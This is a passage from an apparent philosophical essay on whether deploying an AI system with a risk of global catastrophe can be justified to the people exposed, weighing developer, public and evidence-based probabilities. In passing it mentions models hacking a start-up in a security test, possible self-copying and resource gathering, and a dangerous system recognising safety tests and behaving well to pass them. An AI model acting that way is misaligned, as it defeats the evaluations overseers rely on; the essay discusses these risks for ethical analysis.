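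These results are rough because most of the figures concern AI development as a whole, not one launch. Something could also go wrong "on the scale of human civilization" without killing her. The speakers may not hold precise credences. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given a figure of 10 to 20 percent, but in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* he says anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

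The statements from OpenAI raise a further problem for the view that the developer's credence sets prospects, because people within a company can disagree. If "very low" means 1 percent, the person in the example gains 9.5 years by the chief executive's estimate and nothing by the board member's. If the credence that counts is that of whoever makes the final decision, a company could improve everyone's prospects by giving the decision to its most optimistic executive.

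### Justifying the risk at one's own estimate

The developer's credence may still have a more modest use. Suppose that anyone who proceeds must at least be able to justify the risk at their own estimate of it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. A company that believes p is 30 percent and expects the launch to add 10 years cannot defend the launch to the person in the example, because by its own figures she loses 5 years. A company that believes p is 1 percent meets the condition, but it may still be acting wrongly if the evidence doesn't support its belief.

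A person at risk can also apply the test without settling the dispute about p, because she uses the developer's own estimate. For instance, a developer who accepts the top of Amodei's range must, to pass, expect success to give more than 13 extra years to a person with 40 left, and more than 23 to a child with 70 left. These are large benefits, but a developer who expected as much as Bostrom does could pass at almost any estimate of the risk. So the person at risk also needs to know what benefit the developer expects, and whether that estimate is any more reliable than its estimate of p.

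In July 2026 an interviewer from The Economist put a challenge of this kind to Musk, asking whether he still put the chance of disaster at 10 to 20 percent and whether he would board one of his own rockets if it were that likely to explode. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026) that he said he would board it. He also said that perhaps nobody should press a stop button even if one existed, because the most likely outcome was unprecedented abundance for everyone.

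His answer shows that he would accept the gamble for himself. But a passenger on a rocket chooses to board, and someone who values a long life less than Musk does, or fears death more, could refuse. To justify the launch to her, he would have to show that it is good for her, rather than for him, at a p of 10 or 20 percent.

Altman's remark about a 10 percent risk implies a stricter standard than the running example, in which a person facing that risk still expects to gain 5 years. He may expect smaller benefits, or give weight to things the example leaves out, such as future generations. Nobody can check whether OpenAI meets his standard without knowing what he means by "very low".

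One weakness of the test is that it is easiest to apply to candid developers. Critics can use a published estimate of 25 percent against the developer, but they have no figure to cite if the developer never forms an estimate. If failing the test had serious consequences, companies would have a reason to stop estimating the risk. Requiring developers to state and defend a figure before they launch would remove that reason.

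### Häggström's case against the developers

In his paper on risking everything, Häggström places the burden of proof on developers. His main example is Altman's 2025 decision about whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He argues that Altman had an even stronger duty of restraint than the taxi driver at the rising bridge, who puts only four lives at risk and asks permission first. Häggström puts the current risk from AI well into double-digit percentages. He accepts that others may contest that estimate, but thinks developers should have to show before deployment that the risk is small, and that they have failed to do so.

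Häggström finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project, where three physicists studied whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely, but still called for more work in their report. We now know that the first nuclear test, in July 1945, could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Häggström objects that the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead. He sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI found that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and said that the risks needed further research, but released the model anyway.

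Häggström doesn't think the heads of AI companies can plead ignorance, given how often they have spoken about the danger. He suggests four explanations for why they continue. They may think that someone else would build the technology anyway, that humanity will be better off if their own company builds it first, or that they will solve the safety problems in time. They also respond to short-term commercial incentives. He believes all four play a part, but warns that explaining their behaviour does not excuse it.

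### The defence that others would build it anyway

Still, the belief that others would go ahead could be part of a real justification, and Musk has appealed to it repeatedly. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) quotes him as saying in July, "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI." In October he added that someone who takes part may at least be able to steer the technology, according to *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

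The running example can be extended to show what this defence requires. Let r be the probability that a rival will launch if the company holds back, and q the probability that the rival's launch would end in catastrophe. Assume for simplicity that only the first launch matters, that its success adds 10 years whoever carries it out, and that the person gains and loses nothing if nobody launches. Compared with the company's holding back, its launch then changes her expected years by

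(10 − 50p) − r(10 − 50q).

Suppose that p is 25 percent and q is 30 percent. If a rival is certain to launch, the company's launch leaves her 2.5 years better off than holding back would, even though p is above her threshold. If the chance of a rival launch is only 50 percent, the advantage disappears. If the rival is certain to launch but is as safe as the company, the company's launch makes no difference to her.

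The claim that others would build it anyway therefore does not show that a launch benefits anyone. At most it shows that the launch does no additional harm, and it is doubtful that this removes her complaint. A hired killer who takes a job that someone else would otherwise have taken does not worsen the victim's prospects, but the victim surely has a complaint. To claim that the launch benefits her, a company that puts p above her threshold must argue both that its rivals would go ahead and that it is safer than they are.

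The chance that rivals would go ahead depends partly on the developers themselves. Scher and colleagues, who favour an international halt, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This suggests r is high for any single American company. But Scher and colleagues also describe developers as stuck in a collective action problem, where each continues because the others do. Häggström compares this to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if both cooperated.

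*Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk were all calling for a slowdown by September 2026. Altman had also suggested by then that a coordinated plan might be coming, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). A company whose rivals say they want to slow down cannot just assume that they will continue regardless of what it does. It first has to find out whether they would stop if it did.

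Several companies claim to be safer than their rivals, but at most one of them can be the safest. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. People who believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain overwhelming power over everyone else may fear a rival's success almost as much as an accident. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this belief the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The rival can reason in the same way, which leads both companies to hurry.

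### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers can each launch on their own, the most optimistic one effectively decides whether a launch happens. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises even if every developer is careful and honest and makes estimates that are correct on average.

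Suppose the true risk is above the threshold, so nobody should launch. Suppose also that each of five developers has a 20 percent chance of wrongly placing the risk below the threshold. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five avoid the mistake is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one makes it is about 67 percent. With ten developers, it would be about 89 percent.

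The curse also distorts the figure the person at risk would hear. Suppose the evidence supports a p of 25 percent and the developers' estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. About one estimate in five will then fall below 20 percent, as in the calculation above, and the lowest of five estimates will average about 18 percent. At 18 percent, the person in the example appears to gain a year from the launch, but at 25 percent she loses 2.5 years. So if prospects depend on the beliefs of whoever goes ahead, they will tend to look too good even when no developer is careless.

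Real developers make correlated errors because they read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and use similar tests. If all five made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful launch would fall back to 20 percent, so the true figure probably lies between 20 and 67 percent.

Amodei and Musk, who both head AI companies, have each given a range for the probability of catastrophe. Both ranges are well above the 5 percent median among AI researchers in the 2023 survey, so neither man seems to be going ahead because of an unusually low estimate. But the curse applies to any judgement the decision depends on. A developer could be pessimistic about AI in general and still be the one who most overestimates the benefits, its own safety or the certainty that others would proceed.

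One remedy is for each developer to ask what it would mean if it were the only one willing to launch, and to raise its estimate of p accordingly before comparing it with the threshold. Experienced bidders for an oil field similarly bid less than their own estimates suggest, because the winner is often the company that most overestimated how much oil the field contains. Another remedy is to share information before anyone acts. Musk has proposed that the heads of leading AI companies hold regular calls about safety, which he thinks would allow competitors to keep one another in check.

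Giving every developer a veto would produce the opposite error. If a launch were worthwhile and each of five developers had a 20 percent chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that at least one would block it is again 67 percent. A mistaken launch is the more serious error, because a company that waits too long can still launch the next year, but it cannot undo an extinction. The difference is smaller for someone old or seriously ill, who might die during the delay.

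### Financial interest

The unilateralist's curse requires no bias, but developers also have money at stake. OpenAI was worth $730 billion in October 2026, according to Shontell, and Axios describes the leading AI companies as under pressure from shareholders and investors to build quickly. Someone who stands to profit from a venture can come to believe sincerely that it is safe, as Clifford's shipowner did about his ship. Such a person may accept reassuring results at once but ask for a second opinion on alarming ones.

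Unlike random scatter, this kind of error pushes all the developers' estimates in the same direction. If financial interest lowered each of the five estimates in the earlier example by 3 percentage points, the chance that at least one would fall below 20 percent would rise from about 67 to 90 percent. The developers could not fully correct the error by pooling their estimates, because the average would also be 3 points too low.

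Altman has said that he would defy OpenAI's investors if he needed to pause or stop development, and he has put off the company's stock market listing until 2027, calling it "ill-timed" given the safety concerns. Delaying a listing is costly, so it is better evidence than a promise. But it doesn't show that his estimate of the risk is unbiased, because a motivated belief affects whether he would see a need to stop.

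A high estimate can either hurt or help a developer's business. When Amodei says 25 percent, he gives regulators a reason to restrain his company, which might make his estimate more credible. But warnings of danger can also advertise how powerful a product is. The News International reports that some observers made this point about OpenAI in July, when the company was seeking a stock market listing and disclosed that its models had hacked a start-up during a security test. Financial interest can therefore push a developer's private belief and its public statements in different directions, and outsiders hear only the statements.

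## The beliefs of the people at risk

If the developer's credence can't settle what a launch offers another person, perhaps that person's own credence can. On this view, a justification owed to a person has to use the probabilities she accepts. Of two people with the stakes of the running example, the one who puts p at 5 percent expects to gain 7.5 years, and the one who puts it at 30 percent expects to lose 5. Only the second would then have a complaint against the launch, although the system endangers both equally.

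### Respect and consent

The view should appeal to contractualists, because telling someone that she will be fine by the company's figures is a poor justification if she has thought about the matter and believes the figures are wrong. She can reasonably ask why the company's judgement about a risk to her life should count for more than her own.

Medical consent seems to support the same conclusion. If a surgeon puts the risk of an operation at 1 percent and a patient puts it at 30 percent and refuses, he can try to persuade her with the hospital's records, but he may not operate without her agreement, even if he is right. If he knows that she agreed only because she misread 10 percent as 1 percent, he does not have valid consent. A patient's mistaken beliefs can therefore protect her from a risk more easily than they can entitle someone to impose it. But a patient decides mainly for herself,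 whereas nobody can opt out of a fully correlated risk alone. Honouring one person's refusal of an AI launch means refusing it for everyone, including the sick people who wanted it.

The case for respecting a person's judgement is also more plausible for her values than for her beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a man who pays $100 for a ring. If he buys it because he finds it beautiful, there is nothing to correct. If he buys it because he thinks it will let him see the future, the seller is profiting from his mistake.

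In the running example, it is up to each person how much an extra year is worth to her, and her attitude to risk may be up to her too. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) asks whether someone choosing for another person must defer to that person's attitude to risk, given that several attitudes may be equally rational. Even if so, it would not follow that the chooser must also defer to that person's estimate of p, because the estimate is a claim about an AI system, not about her.

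### When people disagree

Suppose contractualists measured each person's complaint by that person's own credence, and everyone had the stakes of the running example. Someone who puts p at 50 percent would have a complaint of 15 years against the launch. The strongest complaint an optimist could have against holding back is 10 years, and only someone certain of success would have it. Anyone who puts p above 40 percent would therefore have a stronger complaint than any optimist. Because contractualists don't add complaints together, one such pessimist would prevail over millions of optimists.

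Larger benefits reverse the result. If success would add 1,360 years, as Bostrom assumes, a single person who is certain of success has a complaint of 1,360 years against holding back, while a person with 40 years left can lose at most 40 by going ahead. In both cases, whoever holds the most extreme belief on the side with more at stake decides the verdict. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the extreme judgement comes from the public instead of a developer.

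An opinion poll does not remove the difficulty, because the median answer may not match what a given person believes. If the public is as divided as the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, some people could have very strong complaints even if the median estimate of the risk is low.

### The duel

Relying on people's own beliefs might seem safer when everyone reaches the same conclusion. An example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, suggests otherwise. Two men have arranged a duel that either could still call off. For each of them, winning is worth 1, losing (and dying) is worth −5, and not fighting is worth 0. Each is 85 percent sure that he will win, so each expects

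0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1

and prefers to fight. But fighting is good for the first man only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and good for the second only if the first man's chance is below 1/6. No single probability makes the duel good for both, so at least one of them is badly mistaken. If each man's prospects depend on his own beliefs, the ex ante Pareto principle nevertheless favours the duel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler do not conclude that anyone should stop it, only that society cannot use the men's agreement to justify it.

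Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. His example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Everyone in the poor country wants the bridge, some because they expect it to end their old way of life and the rest because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin argues that an observer who has only these reasons to go on cannot endorse the bridge, because the reasons conflict, but they don't give him grounds to oppose it either.

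A race between two AI companies could have the same structure as the duel. Each company may welcome the race because it is confident of winning, even though they cannot both win and the loser would end up worse off than if there had been no race.

### Mongin's impossibility result

Mongin also proved that the problem is general. Suppose each person has her own probabilities and values and prefers whatever gives her the highest expected utility. A policymaker choosing for all of them also maximizes expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one set of values, and must adopt every preference they all share. If people differ in both beliefs and values, then under fairly mild technical conditions the policymaker can meet these requirements only by copying one person's probabilities or one person's values. If the policymaker must also respect people's indifference between options, the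 requirements contradict one another.

The duel helps show why. If a policymaker counts the two men equally, fighting yields a total of −4 whoever wins, so she prefers no duel at any probability and overrules them both. Using the first man's 85 percent, she would favor the duel only if she gave his well-being more than 41 times the weight of his opponent's.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the impossibility by requiring society to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Society's probabilities must then be a weighted average of individuals' probabilities, and such averaging has its own difficulties.

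Probabilities can be a poor guide even when people agree on them, as Mongin and Pivato (2019) show in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*. In their example, someone draws a card from a pack that contains a joker. Alice privately learns that the card is not black, and Bob that it is not red. Each thinks there is a 4 percent chance that it is the joker, so both would bet against it. But the card is neither black nor red, so it must be the joker. Mongin and Pivato call this "complementary ignorance". *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) likewise objects that following people's shared beliefs can go against what they would all prefer if they pooled their information. In the same way, two people might agree that p is 10 percent only because each has seen a different half of the worrying evidence.

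### Two repairs

Economists have proposed several ways to keep the Pareto principle without endorsing duels. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed "no-betting Pareto", under which an act is an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs. There must also be some single belief that would make the act better for each of them if they all held it. The duel meets the first condition but not the second.

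Many transactions between people who disagree meet both conditions. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes has an idea for a company and thinks it is 90 percent likely to succeed. Barry thinks it is only 30 percent likely, but he agrees to invest $1 million in return for half the profit. He would gain $4.5 million if the company succeeded and lose his $1 million if it failed, so the deal is worthwhile for him at any probability of success above about 18 percent. Agnes risks nothing, so it is worthwhile for her at any probability above zero. Their disagreement doesn't matter, because the deal would still be worthwhile for both if they agreed on a probability of, say, 50 percent.

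Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a "belief-neutral" criterion, which sets aside what people prefer on their own beliefs. One act is better than another only if it is better under each party's belief and every weighted average of those beliefs. They illustrate it with two men who bet $100 on whether a pillow has a natural filling. Each is 90 percent sure he is right. They have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner will pay $50 to replace it. Each expects to gain $35, but under any of these beliefs the bet only moves $100 between them and wastes $50. The criterion therefore counts against the bet, whereas no-betting Pareto only fails to favour it. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that this is paternalistic, and they intend the criterion for cases where a planner has good reason to think that some people's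 beliefs are distorted.

The belief-neutral criterion sometimes gives no answer. Suppose one of the men thinks the pillow contains poison, and suppose removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100. The bet does more good than harm if he is right, but it still wastes $50 if the other man is right.

### Applying the repairs to a shared catastrophe

These economists wrote mainly about trade and financial markets. Applying their criteria to an AI launch that would either kill or benefit everyone goes beyond the cases they discuss.

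No-betting Pareto's requirement of a shared belief is then very easy to meet. Everyone who would benefit from success has a threshold above zero, so the belief that p is 0 makes the launch good for all of them. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler allow any belief to serve as the shared one, even if nobody holds it or the evidence is against it. They reason that once people disagree, some of them must be wrong, and perhaps all of them are. The requirement excludes the duel because one man's victory is the other's death. A fully correlated risk involves no such conflict, so the requirement excludes only a launch that would leave someone worse off even if it succeeded.

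The test may not exclude even that. The authors acknowledge that an act that fails it can pass once the model includes another possible outcome, in which the act brings everyone "eternal bliss". In finance this is a technical nuisance, but advocates of superintelligence do describe such outcomes. Even a race between AI companies would pass if each company expected to win and the possible outcomes included one in which everybody flourishes for a thousand years.

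The condition that everyone prefer the act on their own beliefs is much harder to meet, because it fails if even one person puts p above her threshold. No-betting Pareto therefore has almost the same implications for a shared catastrophe as the ordinary ex ante Pareto principle applied with each person's own credence.

The table applies both criteria to pairs of people for whom success adds 10 years. The belief-neutral column compares their total expected years.

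| People and their estimates of p | Expected gain by own estimate | No-betting Pareto | Belief-neutral criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 40 years left: 1% and 15% | +9.5 and +2.5 years | Favours launch | Favours launch |
| Two with 40 years left: 1% and 30% | +9.5 and −5 years | No verdict | No verdict |
| Two with 40 years left: 25% and 40% | −2.5 and −10 years | Favours holding back | Favours holding back |
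| A child with 70 years left: 5%; someone with 5 years left: 50% | +6 and +2.5 years | Favours launch | No verdict |

When people have the same stakes, neither criterion gives a verdict if some of them hold beliefs above the threshold and others below it. AI researchers' estimates range from 0 to 100 percent, so they fall on both sides of every possible threshold, and no benefit of success, however large, could produce a belief-neutral verdict.

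The launch in the last row satisfies no-betting Pareto, because both people want it and a shared belief of 5 percent would justify it to both. But by the older person's own estimate, the child stands to lose 30 years. Gayer and colleagues would say that the older person is not acting in good faith, because if she is right she ought to warn the child. The launch fails a stricter condition they consider, under which an act must be better for each person by everyone's beliefs.

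Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner to leave the market alone when their criterion gives no verdict. That advice is hard to apply to AI, because leaving the market alone lets the company launch, and for the people at risk the launch is itself the intervention. A planner could also get more verdicts by excluding some beliefs as unreasonable. Brunnermeier and colleagues allow this when the planner already knows that those beliefs are wrong, which with AI would require evidence about p.

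### People who reserve judgement

Many people have no definite view about p. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study groups whose members each find a range of probabilities plausible and judge one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every probability in their range. They think withholding judgement is informative, since people who do so have some reason not to endorse an option. They therefore consider the principle that if nobody judges one option at least as good as another, society should not do so either.

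This principle runs into spurious unanimity again. Suppose two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to each. In one state of the world the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other state the figures are reversed. Both think the probability of the first state could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Ann cannot say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because her expected gain from the reform is 10 if the probability is 80 percent. Bob cannot say so either, because his expected gain is 10 if it is 20 percent. Under the principle, society therefore cannot say so. Yet their combined loss from the reform is 40 in either state, so a society that counted them equally would prefer the status quo at every probability. Kurata and Nakamura prove that when people's values are sufficiently varied and their beliefs are ranges of probabilities,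 the principle forces society to ignore everyone's values but one person's, even if they all share the same range.

The trouble disappears when the principle covers only choices on which people's values agree, as they would for people with the same stakes in a launch. Suppose that one person thinks p is between 1 and 30 percent, another thinks it is between 10 and 40 percent, and both have a threshold of 20 percent. Neither can rank launching against holding back. Kurata and Nakamura show that for every way of picking one probability from each person's range, society's own range must contain some mixture of the two. If the picks are 30 and 40 percent, society's range must include a figure between them, so society cannot endorse the launch. If they are 1 and 10 percent, its range must also include a figure that favours launching, so society has to reserve judgement, as both people do. A government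 that adopted only the lower figures and approved the launch would be claiming a confidence that neither person has.

### Uninformed and manipulated beliefs

People's beliefs about AI can also change for reasons unrelated to the danger. The public's median estimate of the probability of human extinction was 5 percent with one form of the question and 1 in 30 million with another. If these were people's credences in p, the typical person would expect to gain 7.5 years in the first case and about a minute less than 10 years in the second. Many respondents probably had no settled estimate until someone asked.

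A more serious worry is that, on this view, persuasion alone can change a person's prospects. Taking the middle of each answer band, the event at Harvard raised the typical listener's expected loss in the running example from 15 years to 25, although nothing about AI had changed. A company with a large advertising budget could lower it. If the company convinced people that p was zero, they would have no complaint against the launch, however dangerous it was. They could complain about the deception, but a view on which deceiving people improves their prospects is surely mistaken.

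A defender of the view can reply that respect rules out deception and may also take account of false beliefs. In *Respect for what?*, Grill considers a person who chooses one thing while preferring another, and who would prefer some third thing if she lost her false beliefs. He proposes to respect both her choices and her preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. Similarly, one could assess the launch by the credence a person would have after a fair hearing of the evidence. This is more attractive than using whatever she believes now, but it gives up much of the original view, because the evidence then largely determines which credence counts.

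Another possibility is to let people reason together until they agree. *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism* (Billot and Qu, 2022) models a group whose members repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of people they trust. If everyone has some, but not total, confidence in their own opinion, the group can reach a shared belief. That belief depends on who trusts whom and how they adjust, so a persuasive person whom everyone trusts could lead the whole group astray. Real discussions also don't always produce agreement, as the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament showed.

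A developer who thinks that people overestimate the danger should still respect them by showing them its test results, answering their objections and treating their refusal as more than a public relations problem. It can have these duties to people who disagree even if their beliefs do not determine what the launch offers them. A newborn child has no beliefs about AI, but the launch could still be a very good or a very bad gamble for her.

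## The probability that the available evidence supports

On the evidence-relative view, the evidential probability of catastrophe sets a person's prospects. This is the degree of belief that the available evidence supports, whatever anyone actually believes. A launch can therefore be a good or a bad gamble for a newborn child even if nobody has weighed the evidence about the AI system correctly, and a company cannot improve anyone's prospects by becoming more optimistic or by advertising. But the view needs an account of how evidence supports a particular probability and which evidence counts.

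### Oberdiek's reasonable person

The legal scholar and philosopher John Oberdiek defends a view of this kind in *Imposing Risk* (2017). Kenneth Simons explains it in his Jotwell review, *The Morality of Risking* (2018). On a purely subjective account, the risk is whatever the person acting believes it to be. Oberdiek calls such accounts "suitably practical but insufficiently normative", because they cannot explain why we fault someone who ignored evidence of a high risk and sincerely thought it was low. On a purely objective account, the risk is how often harm actually occurs in cases of the same kind. Oberdiek calls these accounts "suitably normative but insufficiently practical", largely because of the reference class problem.

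His alternative borrows the reasonable person standard from law. Someone who imposes a risk must describe it in a way she could justify to the people exposed to it, and must take reasonable care to find out the relevant facts before she acts. The standard allows for the limits of what people can know. A driver whose brakes fail a day after a proper service has done nothing wrong, but a driver who never has her brakes checked cannot excuse herself by saying she thought they were fine.

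Oberdiek adds that a risk must receive its "gravest characterization". In West Virginia, for example, one should consider the risk coal miners face in the mines, not the lower risk to everyone in coal country. Simons asks how far to take this, since inattentive miners face a higher risk than careful ones, and miners in poor health may face a higher one too. He also doubts that one can always separate the people who impose risks from those who suffer them, because most of us both drive and walk.

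Dividing the victims into finer groups makes little difference when a catastrophe would kill everyone. The other doubt is more serious for AI, because the person in the running example would also benefit from a successful launch. Someone who will die of an illness without new medicine could say that, on the gravest description of her situation, holding back is dangerous.

### Burri's conscientious reasoner

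The reasonable person provides a standard of care, but working out a person's prospects also requires a numerical probability. Burri defines the probability of an event, given some evidence, as the coherent credence that a conscientious and statistically skilled reasoner would have. Such a reasoner spends a significant amount of time looking for relevant data, sets aside what is irrelevant or unreliable, and interprets the rest correctly for the case at hand. Coherence alone would not be enough, because a developer could put p at one in a billion without breaking any rule of probability. Burri quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek's complaint that an epistemology which asks only for coherence allows "opinions that we would normally call ridiculous".

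She then argues that her reasoner often cannot produce a number that fits the case. Her example is a dog owner who wants to know the risk of taking his Pit Bull, Faustus, for an hour's walk. He uses national accident figures and a guess about how much people walk their dogs to estimate a 0.00000137 chance that someone will have an accident. But Faustus's breed has a bad reputation and he lives in a crowded area, while his good nature, leash and experienced owner make him safer.

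The owner could look for data on each of these factors, which might take a very long time. He could guess, multiplying by 10 for the breed and 2 for the crowds, then dividing by 5, 2 and 2 for the rest. Those adjustments cancel out, but for all he knows the true factor for the breed is 1,000. Or he could keep the national figure, which describes the average walk rather than his own.

Burri argues that a principle telling people to act on the size of the risk they impose does not guide them, because they cannot find out how large that risk is. Burri also argues that the principle fails to explain what makes an act wrong. Even an ideal reasoner would usually see that the data do not let her quantify every factor that matters, and would decline to give a figure or even a suitably narrow range. There would then often be no fact about whether the risk was small enough, and it is hard to believe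 that the morality of walking a dog is so often indeterminate. Burri objects that demanding betting odds from the reasoner assumes she has a credence for the odds to measure.

The objection has less force when a rough answer is enough. Burri describes Lisa, an experienced handler who walks a friendly Labrador on a leash in the countryside. Each of these facts makes her safer than average, so the average is an upper limit on her risk. Similarly, the person in the running example only needs to know whether p is above or below 20 percent. A reasoner who could not choose between 2 and 8 percent could still tell her that the launch was a good gamble. But with a new AI system, as with Faustus, some facts suggest a higher risk and others a lower one. The system may have better safeguards than earlier ones but also be more capable of defeating them, and there is no average to start from.

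Burri thinks people should generally follow rules of due care, such as leash laws, instead of relying on individual figures. Society can base these rules on statistics about the activity as a whole. The rules are defensible if they keep the overall risk low enough when people generally follow them, and if no other workable rules would do about as well while restricting liberty less. The purpose of the rules also determines the exceptions. A retired police dog handler who adopts an elderly Labrador may skip a compulsory training course, but a beginner should not take on a Pit Bull that could easily break free of him, even if he always keeps it on a leash.

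This is sensible advice for dog owners, and Burri offers it for activities that society already regulates in a defensible way. For AI catastrophe, the advice only passes the problem from the developer to the regulator. A regulator can require tests and safeguards, but it needs some estimate of the remaining risk to judge whether they make a launch safe enough.

### An event without precedent

Burri's reasoner knows which factors matter but lacks the data to quantify them. The reference class problem comes earlier, when one has to decide which past cases resemble the present one. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much can depend on that decision. If s of n past cases ended in a certain way, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too.

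If the reasoner compares the launch with 100 earlier releases of AI models, none of which ended in catastrophe, the rule gives a p of about 1 percent, and the person in the example expects to gain 9.5 years. If the reasoner instead compares the launch with the arrival of humans on three continents where most large mammals then died out, the rule gives a p of 80 percent, and the same person expects to lose 30 years. The whole difference comes from the choice of cases, though both comparisons are poor and the rule is crude.

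In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) treat the difficulty of choosing comparable cases as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20 percent depending on the data chosen, which is good enough for setting premiums. A Greek exit from the eurozone would have had no exact precedent, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

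AI's own record doesn't help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the future ones that worry people.

Scientists can sometimes estimate the probability of an event that has no precedent. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large impacts, and can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable law connects small AI accidents with large ones. Even a hundred harmless mistakes by a weak system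 provide little evidence about a system capable of hiding its mistakes.

### One credence or several

People could agree on which facts are relevant and still disagree about what those facts support. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in any given claim. Permissivists hold that the same evidence sometimes allows several.

Perhaps the best argument for uniqueness comes from Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose the evidence in a trial allowed a juror to believe either that the defendant was guilty or that he was innocent. She could then take a pill that gave her one of these beliefs at random and be as reasonable as if she had thought the case through, which seems absurd. In the running example, if the evidence allowed both 10 and 30 percent, a developer whose estimate was 30 percent could take a pill that lowered it to 10.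 The expected loss of 5 years would become an expected gain of 5, and the developer would not have misread the evidence.

Permissivists can reply that evidence only changes a starting probability, and that there may be no uniquely rational place to start. Giving every possibility equal weight does not help, because the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. The probability of catastrophe is 50 percent if the list is "catastrophe or no catastrophe", but 25 percent if it is "great success, modest success, recoverable failure or catastrophe".

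Suppose that two careful people start with probabilities of 10 and 40 percent. They agree that a dangerous system would pass a certain safety test half the time, because it might notice that it was being tested and behave well, and that a safe system would pass 95 percent of the time. The system passes, and later it passes a second, independent test of the same quality. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, then gives these results:

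| Starting probability | p after one pass | Expected gain | p after two passes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | +7.2 years | 3.0% | +8.5 years |
| 40% | 26.0% | −3.0 years | 15.6% | +2.2 years |

After one test, they disagree about whether the launch is good for the person, even though they have the same evidence, but after two they agree that it is. Enough evidence can lead people with different starting points to the same conclusion, which is why permissivism hardly matters for vaccines. It matters for AI because tests like these are scarce and seldom independent. If a system that recognised the first test would also recognise the second, passing the second would add almost no evidence.

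In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Miriam Schoenfield gives permissivists an answer to White's pill. A person thinks that her standards for weighing evidence tend to lead her to the truth, so she has good reason to refuse the pill, even if she admits that other people may reasonably use other standards. This explains why a developer should not change its credence at will, but not why the person at risk should accept the developer's standards instead of her own.

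If permissivism is true, the choice between the developer's beliefs and the public's is therefore open again, though only reasonable beliefs qualify. If 10 and 30 percent were both reasonable, Oberdiek's insistence on the gravest description would suggest using 30, at least for a person with little to gain. Another response is to describe her prospects using the whole set of reasonable probabilities.

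The sceptics and the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration still had very different estimates after studying the same arguments. If uniqueness is true, at least one group misjudged the evidence they shared, but the thesis doesn't provide a way to find out which.

### Private evidence and the duty to investigate

The people involved in a launch rarely have the same evidence. Suppose that everything published about a system supports a p of 10 percent, but the developer's unpublished tests raise it to 30 percent. The person in the example gains 5 years on the public evidence but loses 5 on the developer's. The developer cannot defend the launch with the public figure, because it has evidence that the risk is higher.

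Favourable evidence is harder to deal with when it is private. If the published evidence supports a 30 percent probability of catastrophe and unpublished tests lower it to 10, the developer has good reason to think the launch benefits a given person. But she has no reason to believe the developer's announcement of this, because a company with bad results could announce the same thing. Contractualists should probably let private evidence count fully against a launch, but count it in favour only when she, or someone she has reason to trust, can examine it.

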